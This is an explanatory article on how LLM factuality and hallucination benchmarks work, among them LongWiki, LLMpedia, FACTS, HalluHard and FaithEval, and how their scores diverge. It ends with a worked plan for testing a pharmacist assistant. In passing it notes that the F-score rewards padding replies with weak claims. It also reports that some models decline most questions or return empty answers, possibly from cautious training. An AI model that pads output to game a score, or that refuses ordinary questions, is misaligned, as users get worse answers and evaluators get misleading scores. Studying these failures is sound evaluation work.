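
1. Llama-3.1-70B decides whether the reply is a refusal.
2. Llama-3.1-405B extracts the verifiable claims.
3. A program looks for Wikipedia pages with names from the prompt in their titles, and adds the page that the prompt came from. It cuts these pages into short passages and picks the five that most resemble the claim.
4. Llama-3.1-405B decides whether the passages support the claim.

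Bang and colleagues deliberately avoid web search, because they want to measure consistency with the training data.

The second step can miss claims. Bang and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the Japanese empress's flag has a smaller chrysanthemum design than a similar flag, on a white, square background. Their list of claims includes the chrysanthemum, the colour and the shape but omits the size, so an error in the size wouldn't change the score.

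The third step can miss evidence. The program searches for names in the prompt, so it may not search the page of another person mentioned in the reply. A true claim could then count as unsupported even though Wikipedia confirms it. Llama-3.1-405B is also one of the 13 tested models, so it extracts and checks its own claims.

If a reply has *n* claims and the passages support *S* of them, its scores are:

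- Precision: *P* = *S* / *n*
- Recall at 32: *R* = min(*S* / 32, 1)
- F-score: *F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Recall is there because a model could otherwise get a high score by writing very little. Compare a short reply that contains only safe facts with a longer one:

| Reply | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at 32 | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 8 | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Long | 40 | 30 | 75% | 94% | 83% |

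The short reply has higher precision but a much lower F-score. However, the F-score also encourages padding. For a reply with at most 32 supported claims, the formula simplifies to *F* = 2*S* / (*n* + 32). As with guesses on short questions, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half of *F*. For example, a reply with an F-score of 60% would gain from adding claims that are only 31% likely to be right. Once a reply has 32 supported claims, recall can't rise any further, and another claim helps only if it is more likely to be right than the reply's claims are on average.

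The target of 32 is a convention. Song and colleagues set the target separately for each type of prompt, using the median number of claims the tested models made. These medians ranged from 11 for ordinary chatbot requests to 32 for LongFact. A reply with 11 supported claims would get full recall with a target of 11 and 34% with a target of 32. When the target is a median, adding a few models that make many claims can raise the target and lower every other model's score.

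LongWiki therefore tests whether a model can produce many statements that Wikipedia supports, but not whether the 32 claims were the ones the user needed. Its ranking of models only partly matches that of PreciseWikiQA.

### Articles written from memory

Each LongWiki prompt has a corresponding Wikipedia page, but in *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), the models choose the subjects. Each model first wrote an encyclopedia article from memory on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, with links to other subjects. It then wrote articles on those subjects, and so on. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and a DeepSeek and a Llama model wrote about 120,000 each. Smaller runs on particular topics brought the total to about 1.3 million.

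Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's articles at random, and Wikipedia had pages for 567 of the subjects. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, extracted up to ten claims from each article and compared them with the Wikipedia page. The page supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. A person who reviewed a sample of the verdicts agreed with about nine in ten of the "supported" and "undecided" ones, so the large undecided share is probably not due to grading errors.

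The paper, from March 2026, compares the 68.4% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and concludes that the gap is "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem". On this reading, GPT-5-mini knows many obscure facts that Wikipedia doesn't include. The abstract of the September paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), more cautiously states that the undecided claims could be rare knowledge or plausible hallucinations, and that there isn't enough evidence to determine which. The body still repeats the March interpretation.

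Some evidence supports the coverage reading. The share of undecided claims rose with a subject's distance from Vannevar Bush, from 4% at one link to 43% at six, while the share of false claims never exceeded 2%. For an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims and left six undecided. A search of selected websites then supported five of those six, so at least some undecided claims are true.

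But that is a single article, picked for a demonstration. When Saeed and Razniewski checked the random sample against the selected websites instead of Wikipedia, 42.8% of the claims remained undecided. This sample included subjects without a Wikipedia page, so it may have been harder, but the wider search didn't settle most of the doubtful cases.

The low share of false claims is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a source can contradict a claim only if it covers the same detail. A short biography of a minor engineer can show that a model gave the wrong birth year, but probably no source contradicts an invented claim that he taught evening classes in 1931. A model that made up more details as its subjects became more obscure would produce much the same pattern of few contradictions and a growing share of undecided claims.

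In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked three models for facts about 100 things that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait. GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. The September paper warns that some subjects in LLMpedia may also be invented.

The comparison with MMLU doesn't help to decide between the readings, because the gap depends entirely on how one counts the undecided claims, which nobody could check. MMLU has no undecided category, since every question has an answer in the key. If we leave the undecided claims out of LLMpedia too, 97.1% of the rest are true, which is better than the MMLU scores.

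For subjects with a Wikipedia page, the figures show only that between 68% and 99% of GPT-5-mini's claims were true. If half of the undecided claims were false, the real share of false claims would be about 16%, not 1.2%. To narrow the range, specialists could research a random sample of the undecided claims in books and archives. It would take less work to choose subjects with long, detailed biographies, check the claims against a short article alone, and then count how many of the undecided ones the full biography confirms.

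### Counting what the model left out

A fixed target such as 32 claims is a crude way to measure how much a model leaves out. A better method would be to list the facts a good answer could contain and count how many the model included.

Giordano and Razniewski do this in a benchmark called BeQu. They ask a model to list every fact it can about a subject, then compare the list with facts from the subject's Wikipedia page and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these sources support, and recall is the share of the sources' facts that the model listed. None of the 20 models had a recall above 35%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, with a precision of 39%. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 83%, but a recall of only 9%.

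A model with low recall may still have the knowledge. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, and Giordano and Razniewski think safety training may have made it cautious. When they let Claude Opus 4.6 reason for longer, its recall rose from 17% to 31% and its precision fell from 71% to 54%, largely because it made statements more readily. The sources are also incomplete. In a sample of subjects, 20 web documents contained only about 41% of the information found in 200 documents. A larger collection would support more of a model's statements, but it would also contain more facts that the model could omit.

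Nobody wants an answer with every fact from 20 web pages, so some researchers weight facts by importance. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the request and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1, giving *r* and *s*, and combine them:

importance = α*r* + β*s*

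Here α and β set how much each rating counts. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts in the answer divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

Suppose α and β are both 1 and the list for the biography of Mary I has four facts. How she became queen is rated 5 on both scales, which gives it an importance of 2. Three lesser facts are rated 2 on both, which gives each an importance of 0.5. A biography that contains only those three has an ordinary recall of 75% but a weighted recall of 1.5/3.5, or 43%.

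The lower score matches most people's sense of what is missing. But it depends on how a language model rated the importance of each fact, and someone writing about the Tudor laws of succession might rate them differently. Jafari and colleagues found that models covered the few most important facts better than the full list, which is reassuring for ordinary users. They also conclude that models are substantially better at precision than at recall, but in their own results on LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

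### Where the objectivity goes

The verdict is the easiest step to do consistently. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Annotators checked the claims against web pages from approved sites and recorded the passage that decided each verdict. Two more people then judged a sample of 50 claims using the recorded passages, and their verdicts matched the originals in 94% of cases, which is close to the reliability of short-answer grading.

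Finding the evidence is much less consistent. In the VeriScore study, three people judged 50 claims using the same search results, and all three agreed on only 82% of them. Niwa and colleagues had six language models check claims and scored the models on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when given the deciding passage, but between 0.46 and 0.71 when they had to find the relevant text in up to ten web pages. Two tests with the same claims but different graders could therefore give quite different results.

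The choice of sources can matter even more. Jafari and colleagues used the same 183 people as Min and colleagues, but found support for only 13% of GPT-4o mini's claims about them. ChatGPT, an older model, had scored 58% in the original study. GPT-4o mini is unlikely to be that much worse. More plausibly, Jafari and colleagues had less evidence to check the claims against, since their lists had only about 11 facts per person.

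Seeing the full answer can also bias a grader. Niwa and colleagues gave LLM-jp-4, a Japanese open-weight model, each claim with the passage that determines whether it is supported, and the model marked 54% of the claims as supported. When they added the original question and the full answer, it marked 93% as supported, even though they had instructed it to judge only the claim. The verdicts of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed much less. The model that extracts claims needs the surrounding text to work out what a phrase like "the decision" refers to, but it may be safer to hide that text from the model that judges them.

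Niwa and colleagues also had people label whether each claim directly answered the question. All six models were worse at checking direct answers than supplementary claims, although the difference was statistically significant for only three. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so the models' weaker performance on them is hard to see in an average over all claims.

Much of the inconsistency is avoidable. If a tester fixes and publishes the extraction rules, the sources and the date, two laboratories should get similar scores. What a good answer must include would still be a matter of opinion, even if everyone applied the same standard. Fixed rules also wouldn't settle the claims that the sources don't cover. In LLMpedia's sample, undecided claims were about 25 times as common as proven errors. A PreciseWikiQA question avoids both problems because its writer picks a single fact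 that the page contains.

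## Choosing between closed-book questions and other factuality tests

A closed-book test suits a product that answers short questions from memory. Most products also do other tasks, such as summarising files, searching the web or giving advice over a long conversation, and a model that knows the relevant facts can still make mistakes in these. The table compares the tests available for each task.

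| Task | Reference | How objective the verdict is | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | One Wikipedia page | Very: one short answer against a key | Long answers, use of documents or search |
| Using a supplied document | The document | Less: a judge must check every claim in a long reply | Whether the document is true |
| Answering with search | An answer key | Very | Whether the model's sources support its answer, and facts that change |
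| Replying about something made up | The fact that it doesn't exist | Fairly | Mistakes about real but obscure things |
| Advising over several turns | The sources the model cites | Least: a judge must find and read each source | Missing advice, and errors in the sources |

### Answers from memory

PreciseWikiQA, FACTS Parametric and SimpleQA Verified cover general knowledge, and AA-Omniscience covers specialist fields such as law and health. People also often cite TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). Its 817 short questions, asked without documents, make it look similar to these tests, but it measures something else.

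TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of a popular myth, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds. These questions are hard because many texts contain the myth, and a model fails by repeating it. A PreciseWikiQA question about a rare rodent is hard because few texts contain the answer. A model that has learned few obscure facts could therefore do well on TruthfulQA if it has been trained to reject popular myths.

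Bang and colleagues classify TruthfulQA as a test of factuality rather than hallucination, because a model that repeats a myth from its training data is consistent with that data. They also found that some of the answers in the key are wrong and that the scoring penalises models too heavily. The questions have been public for years and are now in training data, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is factual.

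### Answers from a supplied document

FACTS Grounding v2, another of Google's four tests, gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long reply, and an instruction to use only the document. In one example, the user asks how window-cleaning robots work and what they mean for window cleaners. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each check whether the document supports every claim in the reply, and the reply fails if any claim is unsupported.

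A model could pass by writing almost nothing, so the judges also fail replies that dodge the request. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks why a company's revenue fell and gets the reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."

The verdicts are much less reliable than those on short answers, even though the reference is as clear as it could be. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human raters on 320 replies. The published figures imply that the raters found 252 replies fully supported and 68 not. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected only 33 of those 68, along with 42 of the fully supported replies, and agreed with the raters 76% of the time. GPT-5 rejected 46 of the 68, along with 69 of the fully supported replies, and agreed 72% of the time. A judge that accepted every reply would have agreed 79% of the time.

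Suppose the judges made mistakes at these rates for every model. Ignoring replies that dodge the request, a model whose replies were always fully supported would score 78%, and one whose replies never were would score 42%. A 10-point gap between two models' scores would then reflect a true gap of about 28 points.

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a client's own documents, runs a narrower test. Its leaderboard has models summarise documents, and the company's own detection model flags summaries that the documents don't support. Vectara replaced its original documents with a richer set because the leading models all had similarly high scores. Using a single fixed detector makes the scores repeatable, but the detector's errors will also recur. A summary can pass even if it leaves out the document's main point.

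Neither test shows what happens when a document contradicts what the model has learned. FaithEval (Ming et al., 2024) covers that case. Some of its passages lack the answer, some contradict themselves, and some contradict well-known facts, such as one in which the moon is made of marshmallows. A model given that passage must answer "marshmallows", not "rock", to be marked correct.

Marking is easy because the passage determines the answer, but it is harder to decide whether a high score is desirable. Following the document is right for an assistant that reports the terms of a contract, but it could do harm if the document is a leaflet with a misprinted dose. Bang and colleagues, who include FaithEval in HalluLens as a test of intrinsic hallucination, note that developers must decide whether following instructions or stating true facts matters more in their application.

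### Answers with search

Ordinary closed-book questions are a poor test of search when a model is given a search tool. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 with search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

FACTS Search makes the search harder. About half of its 1,884 questions started as simple questions about obscure subjects, and a program then replaced the subject's name with a description. For example, "Where was John Lennon born?" could become "Where was Yoko Ono's spouse born?" Other questions require the model to combine information from several Wikipedia pages or to follow links in Google's database of facts. For one, the model must name the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, which is *Grave of the Vampire*. People wrote another 328 questions that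 no single search would answer.

All models use the same search engine, Brave, so the test compares how well they search rather than which search engine they have. Each question stayed in the set only if three people agreed that its answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. The grader compares a short reply with an answer key, as in a closed-book test.

The test grades only the final answer, so a model gets full credit for a right answer even if the page it found doesn't support that answer. The five-year rule also excludes recent and changing facts, which are a common reason to search.

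Much of *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is about changing facts. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked the replies to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

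None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but some presented outdated information as current or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, and people are more likely to disagree about "civic responsibility" than about a date. But asking the questions every day can reveal that a chatbot is wrong one day and right the next, which asking them once can't.

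### Things that do not exist

NonExistentRefusal, a companion to PreciseWikiQA in HalluLens, tests whether a model declines to describe things that don't exist. Bang and colleagues make up medicines, plants, animals and bacteria by shuffling parts of real names, and use models to invent businesses, events and products.

The grader only has to decide whether the reply treats the made-up thing as real, which is usually easy. But it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist, and it could come to exist later. Bang and colleagues, for example, use a made-up Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. A real bookshop with that name could open there, and there is already a Storyhouse in Chester, a theatre with a library. A reply that mentions the Chester one as a possible mix-up would be helpful.

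A model can pass this test and still invent details about real things. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about made-up artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones, using the same templates for both. Models tended to decline the made-up items and get the obscure ones wrong. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves enough trace in the training data to encourage a guess, but too little to make it right. A tester should therefore include both kinds. The real items also expose a model that passes by refusing every unfamiliar name.

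### Advice over several turns

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. The tested model answers one, another language model acting as the user asks a follow-up, and the tested model answers again, for three turns in all. Each prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

Outside programming, a judge based on GPT-5-mini picks out claims and looks for the cited source. It searches up to five times and can open whole web pages and PDFs, whereas earlier methods relied on the short extracts that search engines return. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or its text doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists but doesn't support the claim, because the test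 uses questions whose answers would not change.

The paper, from February 2026, gives these shares of hallucinated claims for two models with and without web search:

- Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 60.0% to 30.2% on average, and from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines.
- GPT-5.2 with thinking fell from 53.8% to 38.2% on average, and from 74.0% to 48.8% on medical guidelines.

(The averages include programming, where the rate is the share of whole replies with an invented package, function or installation command.)

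Opus 4.5's 86% hallucination rate on medical claims is better read as the share of claims that a user could not confirm from the source given than as the share that were false. Without search, a model has to recall both a fact and a document that states it, and a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination.

Search prevents most bad references, but many claims still go beyond what their sources contain. On the research questions, search reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims still had unsupported content. Fan and colleagues attribute some of the remaining unsupported content to the models being unable to open research papers in PDF form from the links they found. With search, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 slightly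 worse on legal cases, though both differences are small enough to be chance.

In the domains that require citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. In programming, the rate fell, apparently because follow-up questions narrowed the task. A test with one question per conversation would miss both effects.

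HalluHard's verdicts take the most work and are the least certain. Two postgraduate students took about ten hours to check roughly 120 claims from ten replies, and they agreed on 92.5% of the decisions about content. The automatic judge matched their consensus 87.9% of the time. HalluHard also samples only five claims from each reply and gives no credit for completeness, so a model loses no points for leaving out an important warning.

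One weakness of tests like LongWiki is that a claim that doesn't match a Wikipedia page may come from another text in the training data. Fan and colleagues therefore also ask for citations, which identify the text to check. However, a model may find a citation afterward for something it learned elsewhere, so a good citation is evidence that the cited text supports the claim, but not that the model learned it there.

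### Whether one score can stand in for another

The December 2025 FACTS results cover 15 models on closed-book questions, supplied documents, search and questions about images, so they can be used to check whether running only the cheapest test would be enough.

For closed-book and document scores, the squared differences between the models' ranks add up to 402. Spearman's formula gives

ρ = 1 − (6 × 402) / (15 × 224) ≈ 0.28

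With 15 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or absent. Search scores have a correlation of 0.23 with closed-book scores and 0.04 with document scores. Closed-book scores correlate most strongly with image-test scores, at 0.54, perhaps because the image test also requires knowledge that isn't in the prompt.

OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on the closed-book questions and 36.2% on the document-based test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% and 69.9%. Someone who used closed-book scores to choose between them for a summarising tool would have picked o3, the worse model for that job.

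Averaging the tests can hide large differences between models. o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same overall FACTS score, 52.0 and 51.3, and are within two points of each other on search and images. But Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on closed-book questions and 62.1% on documents, while o3's scores were nearly the reverse.

Some of these differences arise because refusals lower a closed-book score. GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the questions and scored only 16%. When models are ranked by accuracy on the questions they attempted, it rises from 14th to 7th, which is also its rank on documents. Across all 15 models, though, this change raises the correlation with document scores only from 0.28 to 0.34, so refusals explain little of the mismatch.

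The rule that one unsupported claim fails a whole reply probably matters more. Suppose every reply contains 20 claims and mistakes are independent. A model that gets 98.2% of its claims right would then pass 70% of the time, and a model that gets 95% right would pass 36% of the time. Those pass rates are almost exactly the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3, so a gap of 34 points could come from a difference of about three points per claim. Longer replies also fail more often. At 98% accuracy per claim, a model passes 82% of the time with 10 claims per reply but only 45% with 40. A closed-book answer is graded on one fact, so its length has almost no effect on the score.

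Judging errors also affect the comparison. If the judges' error rates were the same for every model, they would shrink the gaps without changing the order. But o3's score of 36.2% is below the 42% that those error rates would give a model with no supported replies. Either the judges failed many of o3's replies for evading the request, or they were stricter with its replies than with those in the sample. The judges may also rate their own writing too highly, and both rank in the top three. Any general bias towards a company's models can't be strong, since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini come last.

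The choice of questions also affects how models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks second on closed-book questions and 13th on search. The search test includes questions that earlier or unnamed Gemini models had failed to answer even with search, which puts similar models at a disadvantage. Gemini 3 Pro still came first, so the disadvantage does not affect all of Google's models equally.

Rules and selection probably don't explain everything. Recalling stored facts and reading carefully are different abilities, and a small model can read carefully without having stored many facts. As a separate check, HalluHard tested Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 on medical guidelines without search and found nearly the same hallucination rate, 85.9% and 85.6%, although Gemini 3 Pro had answered two and a half times as many FACTS Parametric questions correctly.

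### What developers report

The companies that build the leading models don't agree on a standard test. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and an internal set called 100Q-Hard, all without search. The main measure was the net score. On 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview was right on 60.1% of questions and unsure on 12.9%, for a net score of 33. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro listed SimpleQA Verified and the combined FACTS score.

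The section on hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses real ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, instead of closed-book questions. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures.

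Conversations that users flagged for errors are closer to real use than closed-book questions are. But they were selected because earlier models failed on them, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. As with adversarial filtering, this selection can also make a new model look better than it is, if many of the conversations came from models that resemble GPT-5.6 Sol. Users also flag only the errors they notice.

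An earlier OpenAI test used thousands of prompts designed to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. AIGazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reports that GPT-5.2 with thinking was wrong in 0.8% of its claims, and that 5.8% of its replies had at least one major error. By comparison, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5, a later model, had the highest accuracy of any model at the time on AA-Omniscience, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, so it was wrong on about 37% of all the questions.

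The newer model's error rate is 46 times higher partly because AA-Omniscience's questions are deliberately hard, while most claims in a conversation are easy. The two rates also measure different units, since one counts questions and the other counts claims. A closed-book error rate therefore can't predict how often users will see an error, but it may still be useful for comparing models. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both the conversation-like prompts (1.5% of claims wrong, compared with 1.1%) and FACTS Parametric (43% correct, compared with 56%). This is only one pair of models, and the two tests may have used different settings.

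### Choosing tests for a medical assistant

Suppose a British company is building an assistant for pharmacists that searches clinical guidelines and cites them. Advice on metformin, a diabetes drug, can show what each test would add. NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, has advised reviewing the dose when a patient's eGFR (a measure of kidney function) falls below 45 and stopping the drug when it falls below 30.

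The most important test is a conversation like those in HalluHard, because it is closest to what the product does. For example, a pharmacist might ask about metformin and kidney disease, add that the patient's eGFR is 38, and later report that it has dropped to 28. The assistant should then change its advice from reviewing the dose to stopping the drug. Clinicians should write the opening questions from current guidelines, since HalluHard's come from guidelines published before 2023. They should also record false advice, unsupported citations and missing warnings separately. HalluHard combines the first two and does not count missing warnings, which could be the most dangerous of the three.

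Two medical benchmarks could supplement closed-book questions from Wikipedia. Lu, Liu and colleagues built MHB, which tests for hallucinations in medical dialogues and in the analysis of case reports, using questions designed to make models err. HealthBench Professional measures the quality of replies to clinicians more broadly. Longer replies tend to score higher, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. After this adjustment, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5.

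The company should then test reading separately from searching by giving the assistant the guideline page and asking when to stop metformin. In a second version, which applies FaithEval's method to the company's own documents, the testers change the threshold on the page from 30 to 25 and ask what the page recommends. An assistant that still answers 30 is relying on memory and would probably give outdated advice after a real change to the guideline.

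Next, the testers switch off the search tool, and the assistant should tell the pharmacist that it can't check the guideline. OpenAI runs a general test of this kind, in which GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of failing to mention the broken tool was ten times GPT-6 Astra's. The testers should also ask about invented medicines with plausible names, mixed with rare but real ones. The real ones are needed because an assistant could avoid being fooled by invented medicines by rejecting every unfamiliar name, which would make it useless to a pharmacist with an unusual prescription.

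Closed-book questions come last here. A question such as "Below what eGFR does NICE advise stopping metformin?" has a short answer that anyone can mark, and a few hundred like it would show with little effort what the assistant might say from memory when search fails. Wrong answers should carry a heavy penalty, such as the 9 points used with a 90% confidence threshold. A general score on Wikipedia questions would add little, because pharmacists won't be asking about topics like sports.

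The company should set a separate pass mark for each test instead of averaging the scores, since a good score on invented medicines can't make up for bad advice about real ones. It also needs to test enough conversations to catch rare failures. If clinicians read 300 conversations and find no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no failures in 300 about 5% of the time. At 10,000 conversations a month, a 1% rate would mean 100 dangerous replies, so clinicians would need to keep reading samples after the launch.
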